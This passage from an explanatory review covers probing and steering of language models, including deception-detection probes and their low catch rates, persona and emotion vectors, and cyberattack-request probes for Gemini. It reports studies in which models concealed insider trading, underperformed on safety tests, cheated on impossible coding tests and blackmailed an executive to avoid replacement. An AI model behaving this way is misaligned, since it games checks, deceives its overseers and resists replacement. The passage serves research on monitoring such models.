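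*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) also distinguishes what a layer contains from what the network uses. It proposes looking for directions in the sum of the gradients of a component's outputs with respect to its inputs, instead of in the activation, because this vector depends on what the network does with the activation.

### From false statements to deception

Detecting falsehood is not the same as detecting deception, because a model also outputs falsehoods by mistake, in fiction or at a user's request. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false, by making misleading statements. A probe for falsehood would miss such statements.

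Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to detect the intention to deceive. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe gets activations from only an incomplete statement, such as "The blue whale is the", and has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

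The probe generalised from these simple facts to a model concealing insider trading and to one deliberately underperforming on safety tests, with AUCs above 0.96. But it sometimes responded to completely honest answers. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect the difference between stating facts and inventing things.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks deceptive answers above honest ones. A monitor also needs a threshold, which has to keep false alarms rare because most answers are honest. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches half the lies and flags 1% of honest answers raises about 20 false alarms for every lie it catches.

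*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open models. A lie here is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets.

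In the hardest dataset, the model falsely claims not to know something it has been shown to know. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at the middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

### Why one deception probe is not enough

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, to find out what determines their performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

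With Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions, the average AUC over ten datasets was 0.689 on Gemma. The AUC for deliberate underperformance was only 0.518, although the original probe had done very well on this with the larger Llama model. Using the instructions that worked best overall raised the average to 0.721, and using the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797. For lies told under pressure, instructions about pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697.

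The 0.797 figure is too optimistic for a new situation, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing how the probes performed on it. They report that experiments on synthetic data suggest similar gains when the type of deception is known in advance. Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the answers within a dataset, though some of it may be specific to that dataset.

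Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two roles. In three of four models, the middle-layer direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed in Qwen.

For denials of knowledge, however, it mostly detected the wording. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset were denials, so a rule that only checks for a denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." On these, the character directions did no better than random directions could.

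They then computed a knowledge direction by writing the same denials after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and taking the difference of means. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The result is encouraging because the wording of the answers cannot explain the separation, though differences between the questions might.

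None of the six detectors they compared at strict thresholds caught more than 47% of the lies in any model when allowed to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers. They also cite Cooney and colleagues (2026), who tested detectors on models that were trained to lie and showed evidence of believing what they denied. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models, while a language model that read the written reasoning still did well.

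### Whether code is correct

Code allows a stricter test than ordinary statements, because running a program against test cases gives a label that does not depend on common belief. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found a direction by contrasting correct and incorrect programs in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then used it to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

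The study compared 576 combinations of models, data and methods on two benchmarks. HumanEval contains short, self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench contains tasks that use external software libraries. The difference of means generally worked better than the direction of greatest variation among the pairs. Almost everything else depended on the benchmark. With one set of prompts, averaging activations over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65–75% compared with 50–64% for averaging.

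Accuracy also depended on the source of the training programs. On BigCodeBench, it averaged 52% for directions computed from the benchmark's own data, 35% for directions from another benchmark's programs and 22% for directions from synthetic programs. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%.

Correct and incorrect programs often differ in style as well as correctness, so Ribeiro and colleagues expected a better direction from pairs that differ only in one bug. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of this kind but only 19.6% accurate at choosing among the benchmark's candidates, compared with an average of 56.7% for directions from the benchmark's own programs. On HumanEval, accuracy at choosing among candidates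 fell much less, from 52.8% with the benchmark's own programs to 47.6% with the edited pairs.

Part of the failure came from choosing the wrong layer. Selecting the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a solution is different from judging an independent attempt. The artificial bugs may also differ from the mistakes models make. Carefully matched examples can therefore remove one misleading clue and still produce a direction for the wrong concept.

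### Splitting a direction by context

CARE, the method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, allows for both of their reasons why a direction may not transfer: misleading clues and real differences in encoding. It learns one shared direction w and, for each context z, an additional direction r_z perpendicular to it:

logit = w·h + r_z·h + b

The method fits all these directions together. One part of the training objective measures the error of the full formula, and another keeps each r_z from becoming useless by requiring it to predict the concept by itself. An optional penalty favours a shared direction that works equally well in every context. If the context of a new input is unknown, the probe uses only w.

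One of their concepts was whether a subject is singular or plural. The contexts were simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural ones had a relative clause. The table shows accuracy when the test data kept this link, removed it or reversed it, for activations from the tenth layer of two models:

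| Model | Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-2 | CARE, shared part | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-2 | CARE, both parts | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |
| Ministral 3B | Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Ministral 3B | Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
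| Ministral 3B | CARE, shared part | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Ministral 3B | CARE, both parts | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |

A rule that labels a subject plural whenever it has a relative clause would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means scored very close to this, so it evidently tracked the relative clause rather than grammatical number. CARE's shared direction avoided most of this problem, but in Ministral, adding the context-specific part brought it back completely.

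The difference of means still worked for interventions. When the test data had no link, adding or removing this direction in GPT-2 made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one. Neither version of CARE did this at that layer. A direction can change the output as intended even though it does not measure the concept, as was also true of Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely text.

For toxicity, the contexts were the groups that statements were about. Statements about LGBTQ people made up 65% of the training data, and statements about seven other groups made up 5% each. Each test set focused on one of those seven groups. In Ministral, average accuracy across these test sets was 69.4% for the difference of means, 72.6% for logistic regression, 79.0% for CARE's shared direction and 73.2% for both parts together. At the ninth layer of GPT-2, both parts together did best, at 64.5%,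 compared with 61.7% for the shared direction.

The shared direction also had the highest average accuracy on five groups absent from training. One direction was therefore often enough to measure a concept, provided the method chose it well. The extra directions were more consistently useful for interventions. Someone must label the contexts beforehand, so CARE cannot correct for a misleading clue that nobody has thought of.

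Karlekar and colleagues test whether a concept needs the extra parts by swapping them between contexts and measuring how much accuracy falls. In artificial data where they knew the answer, the drop was close to zero when one direction was enough and large when the contexts needed different directions.

### Concepts that form a circle

The circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week poses a different problem. If Monday is at an angle of 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, day number k has the position

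(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are at −0.90. This one coordinate cannot identify every day because some days share a value. A threshold of 0.8 still separates Monday from the rest, and the same threshold works for each of the other days along its own direction. All seven directions lie in one plane, but seven linear probes could each be perfectly accurate, so a researcher might conclude that the model has seven separate concepts.

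Steering shows the difference more clearly. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Thursday misses Friday and lands outside the circle, on Wednesday's side of Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires rotating the activation within the plane, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

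## Steering language models along trait directions

No fixed vector can move every day of the week forward by one, but a fixed vector can make a language model's answers funnier, ruder or more flattering. To steer a model, a researcher picks a layer and replaces its activation h at each token of the answer with

h' = h + αv

where v is the concept direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The weights stay the same, and the extra computation is one addition per token.

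### What a push tests

Adding αv to an activation h, with α > 0, always raises the reading of a probe along v, because v·h' = v·h + α‖v‖². Since this increase is guaranteed, the useful evidence is the change in the model's text. If the text gains the trait, the later layers respond to this direction, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish. For a small α, an output F changes by about α∇F(h)·v. TCAV calculates the effect of this small step from the gradient, while steering takes the step.

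A large steering step can have effects that no small step has. Suppose a later neuron outputs v·h − 10 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and v·h stays between 0 and 5 on all ordinary text. The neuron then always outputs 0 and doesn't affect the model's normal behaviour. Adding 8 to v·h raises its highest values to 13, where the neuron outputs 3. The text may then change because of a neuron that is never active on ordinary text.

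Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the push small, comparing v with random directions, and subtracting v when the model already shows the trait. It also helps to know how large the push is relative to the model's activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) scale the vector by the layer's average activation length, so a strength of 0.05 means a push 5% as long as the average activation.

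### From a trait description to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, introduced persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe and reran it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers Chen's team had found most effective. It has four steps:

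1. A language model turns a description of the trait into five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen's team in keeping only answers that score at least 50 for coherence and for matching their prompt.
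4. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtracts the average for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging ones.

The resulting vector is a difference of means. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and a model prompted to be evil advises keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Both groups of answers respond to the same questions, so subtracting the means largely cancels out the topic. But if the model also sneers whenever it plays an evil character, the vector will include sneering.

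Chen's team focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), and also provided vectors for traits such as humour. Their method is easy to extend, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the method's prompt-writing step for 240 traits.

### Reading a trait before and after fine-tuning

Projecting an activation onto a persona vector gives a reading of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested these readings with system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels of intensity. The readings rose roughly in line with the intensity, but only weakly for hallucination. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the sycophancy direction barely separated advice centred on disagreeing with the user from advice with no disagreement (AUC 0.57).

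Persona vectors can also detect changes from fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen's team could predict and control such shifts in personality with their vectors. The paper explains this with a simple case in which fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation. If b = αv, the fine-tuned model is the original model steered along v with strength α, and a researcher could measure the shift by running the same texts through both models. But if b is perpendicular to v, the measurement along v stays the same even if the model behaves very differently.

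Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied earlier checkpoints, from the initial training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They could extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and rudeness after only 0.22% of this training, while humour barely emerged by the end. Vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's one true direction for a trait, since a very different vector can also work. Sharing a component with the final vector may be enough.

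### Traits that steering can and cannot raise

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by at most 10 points under the strongest steering, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were neither. They left out the remaining trait for gpt-oss-20b because their method could not produce examples of it.

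All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering most affected traits the models normally avoid, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on deviations from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. The scale exaggerates this contrast, because a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only 5 points. Subtracting the vectors would better test whether the natural traits depend on them.

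They also added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered so much that both scores fell by more than 20 points, which never happened when one of the traits was natural.

### What a strong push costs

Izawa and colleagues found that the text became incoherent as they increased the steering strength, and that this happened at lower strengths when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that is the usual measure of general ability, changed by less than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's written answers were incoherent.

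Steering can lower MMLU scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a related method, feature steering, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering the model towards "emotional" cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 33.3%. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but was much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them.

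A steering vector's average effect also hides differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same vector had a strong effect on some prompts, no effect on others and the opposite effect on a few.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. From the resulting vectors, they removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the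 influence of unrelated features.

In one check, a user said that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers. Since the rest of the wording was identical, the vector must respond to more than emotional words.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared reading emotion vectors with steering along them. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with its "blissful" reading and −0.74 with its "hostile" reading. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations on the descriptions of half the activities raised their scores by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across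 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's reading and its steering effect was 0.85.

That push was half as long as a typical activation and was applied at several layers, so the model may have been processing activations unlike any it normally produces. The experiments on behaviour used strengths of at most 0.1. In one of them, the model had to write code to pass tests that were impossible to pass legitimately. It could admit failure or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. As the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70%. Over the same range for "calm", it fell from about 65% to 10%. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without visible signs of emotion in the text, so someone reading the answers would not have noticed the steering.

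One vector can also change several behaviours at once. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic, to the point of encouraging a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. Subtracting it reduced sycophancy but made the answers harsher.

Stronger steering toward an emotion didn't always produce more of the same behaviour. In a simulated company, an earlier version of the model had the opportunity to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering and 72% when steered toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. When it was steered toward "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company instead. Testing only the highest strength could have suggested that anger has little to do with blackmail.

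There is also some evidence that the model uses the "desperate" direction when it isn't being steered. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, activation along this direction before the model's answer tended to be higher in versions that led to more blackmail. But six versions is a small sample, and they may differ in other ways.

In the same study, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character hides it. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% across scenarios, compared with 6.7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions. But the ordinary documents with the highest probe readings contained little recognisable emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

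### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods that learn from labelled examples used 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

To test steering, they had the model follow ordinary instructions while they pushed it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

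score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. These are the averages for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
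| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector for both detection and steering. In detection, it was statistically tied for first place with the difference of means and the linear probe. In steering, prompting came first, followed by fine-tuning, and the linear probe was close to the bottom.

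A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then look for one that matches the concept. Choosing the direction that best detected the concept in the labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, argues that sparse autoencoders can beat the simple methods.

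Two features of the benchmark limit what we can learn from it about traits. Many of its concepts are close to single words, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it. A vector can therefore capture the difference between the two models' styles, which does not help steer a model towards the concept.

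Trained vectors also outperform simple ones at steering traits. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on the persona vectors dataset at equal coherence. The difference of means scored 49.8 for trait expression in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The best method, which learns to mimic the effect of a prompt, scored 99.1 and 87.2.

### Why the best detector can steer badly

The earlier example of two neurons with correlated noise explains much of the probe's failure. In that example, the best classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.78, −0.62). Adding this vector to the activations raises the first neuron by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62, although the concept affects only the first. In a language model, unwanted changes like the one to the second neuron can garble the text before the steering is strong enough to make the concept noticeable.

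Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions between these two extremes, using the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and I the identity matrix. In the two-neuron example, the direction is 39 degrees from the difference of means when λ is 0, 22 degrees when it is 1 and 4 degrees when it is 10. As λ grows further, the direction approaches the difference of means.

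The experiments compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could do better simply by disturbing the model more. They covered truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of a neuron, with AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times this variance, which gave directions much closer to the difference of means. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

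This matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about equally well, and an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect than the difference of means. But that gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. So there is good evidence that the best detector and the best steering vector differ, but not that any one setting of λ always steers best.

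In the transfer experiments, moved probes had an advantage over moved steering vectors partly because the probes were measured by AUC, which has a maximum of 1, and their scores were close to it. On a scale without this ceiling, the moved probes kept 65–79% of their performance, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of 12 comparisons.

Sadeghi and Becker also show why a random direction is a useful comparison. They steered the three models towards admitting ignorance on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of these questions that the models declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Uncertain answers are therefore fairly easy to change by steering in any direction, but most of the effect came from the chosen direction.

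### Which components write a direction

Steering adds a vector from outside the model, but researchers can also look for the parts of the model that produce the direction. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in one layer contributed most to the vector for all six traits they studied.

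Setting the output of these heads and a few similar ones to zero sharply lowered the trait score when Qwen was prompted to show a trait. Removing random heads had no such effect. Removing heads gives better evidence of what the model normally uses than adding a vector does, because it takes away something the model was already computing. Steering only the three heads also damaged coherence less than steering at the usual place. With coherence at 80 or above, Qwen's average humour score was 60.7 when only the three heads were steered, compared with 17.8 at the usual place. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

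In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back to the features that contribute to them. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most such studies trace how much each feature contributes to the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues traced contributions to the probe's score instead, and compared the features that contribute to the score with those that contribute to the logit.

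In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only for the toxic-language probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token in every prompt and left the probe's score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

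This conclusion seems too strong. They selected the first group of features partly because those features did not appear in the explanation of the next token, so it is not surprising that removing them left the token unchanged. A concept may also affect the text several sentences later. Removing the features that both explanations shared lowered the toxicity score even more, by 66 points, and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in Llama-3.2-1B removing the probe's own features hardly changed its truthfulness score.

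The tracing is more convincing for finding out what a probe responds to. Two features from the first layer, one for insults to a person's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs, carried most of the toxicity signal. For sentiment in film reviews, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts but responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected the type of text. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, even when they were part of a name.

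## Concept probes in the largest deployed models

Many of the language models in these studies are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. A company that adds a probe to a product has to run it on a much larger model, for every request, on text that nobody has selected. Whether probes scale to this involves four questions:

- Cost: how much computation does a probe add?
- Length and variety of inputs: does a probe trained on short, tidy texts work on whatever users send?
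- Model size: are concepts as easy to read and steer in large models as in small ones?
- Number of concepts: can researchers find hundreds or thousands of directions without labelling examples of each?

### What a probe costs

In Llama-3.3-70B, each token's activation has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 16,000 operations. The model's forward pass needs the same two operations for nearly all of its 70 billion parameters, or about 140 billion operations per token. The probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation. Having a second model of the same size read the text would double it.

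The probe adds so little computation only because the model already has to compute the activations to answer the user. Running the model only to get activations for a probe takes the full 140 billion operations.

A thousand probes would add about 0.01% to the computation. A million would add 16 billion operations, or 12%, so a developer would run out of labelled examples long before computing power. Memory is a tighter limit. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes. A deployed probe can discard each activation after reading it, but training repeatedly uses the activations of many prompts.

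### Finding a cyberattack request in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt. The concept is hard to isolate because people who defend computers ask similar questions. For example, a student may ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

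Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. An ordinary linear probe fails at this because it averages over all n tokens:

score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average score is 4.5. In a million-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

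Taking the highest token score instead of the average prevents this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe will wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts but 63% of harmless million-token prompts. One design that used the maximum flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. In the Gemini version, a small neural network first converts each activation h into another list of numbers, y. The probe then computes

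score = a₁(v·y₁) + a₂(v·y₂) + … + aₙ(v·yₙ)

where each weight aⱼ is proportional to exp(q·yⱼ) and the weights add up to 1. Training sets both q and v. The full probe adds up the scores of several such "heads", each with its own q and v. Dilution remains a problem, however. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, 100 of them still have only 1.5% of the weight in a million-token prompt.

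Kramár and colleagues tried two remedies. MultiMax takes the highest value of v·y for each head. The other design, which they selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average. Tokens outside a window cannot dilute its average, and one odd token usually affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum.

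The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to test about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar to MultiMax on its own.

### Error rates and the second classifier

All the test data differed in some way from the training data. The table shows how often each method wrongly flagged ordinary requests and how often it missed attacks, including attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation:

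| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
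| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.2% |

The weighted error also covers other tests, such as harmless questions about security. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The weighted error can therefore be low even when many attacks are missed.

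The window design and AlphaEvolve's design largely solved the problem of length without training on long prompts. Both still missed about twice as many attacks in multi-turn conversations as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The window probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

One variant of the window probe had a weighted error of 2.5%, which was lower than the 3.7% of the smaller Flash Lite but higher than the errors of Flash and Pro. Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms all the language models, but "comparable" seems fairer, especially as the uncertainties are large. Retraining the same design from a different random start can change the result, so they trained each probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

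The probes are over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models, so a system can run a probe on every prompt and use a language model only when the probe is uncertain. The system treats prompts with very low probe scores as harmless and those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending too many prompts raised the error again, which suggests that the probe correctly classified some prompts that the language model got wrong. The uncertainty ranges of most combinations overlap, so their ranking is unclear.

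Google used these findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not state in the main text which probe design Google chose or how well the probes work on live traffic.

### What the new designs lose as explanations

The two linear probes in the table score every token with the same vector w, which a researcher could compare with other concept directions or use for steering. The other probes pass each activation through a hidden layer first, so the change to the activation that raises the score most can differ from token to token. Researchers can still use these probes to identify the words that triggered an alarm, but the probes provide no single concept direction. Their low error rates are therefore not evidence that Gemini represents cyberattacks as a direction. Using random labels, Hewitt and Liang also showed how much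 a probe with a hidden layer can learn by itself.

The Gemini probes' improvement may come more from how they combine tokens than from their hidden layer. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with more complex ones on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the linear probes could barely detect a concept, the complex probes also performed close to chance on it. The main comparison doesn't isolate the hidden layer's effect, because every attention or window probe in it has a hidden layer.

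### High-stakes conversations

Averaging over the text works well for some concepts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, including an attention probe with no hidden layer, to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of which came from real people.

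The attention probe and two other designs that use the whole conversation did best overall. Probes that took the maximum usually did worse, although they did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues. This is likely because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, while a cyberattack request can occupy one sentence in a million-token prompt. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on the concept.

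The probes had about the same AUC as fine-tuned or prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used around a millionth of the computation. This ratio matches the earlier calculation, since a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters had higher AUCs. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

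Neither is good enough to block users directly, but developers can use a probe to choose which conversations a slower model should check. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This combination did better than either method alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, so the two methods seem to make different mistakes.

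Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also improved it noticeably. With more of these examples, the probe beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

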